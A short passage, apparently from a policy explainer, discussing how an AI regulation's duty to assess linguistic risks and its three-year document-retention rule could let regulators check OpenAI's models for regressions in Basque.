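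OpenAI could probably meet this duty to consider linguistic risks without comparing two model versions in Basque. But the Act also requires companies to keep the documents behind their assessments for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. If OpenAI included per-language comparisons in its assessment, regulators could check for regressions in Basque even if the company never published the results.
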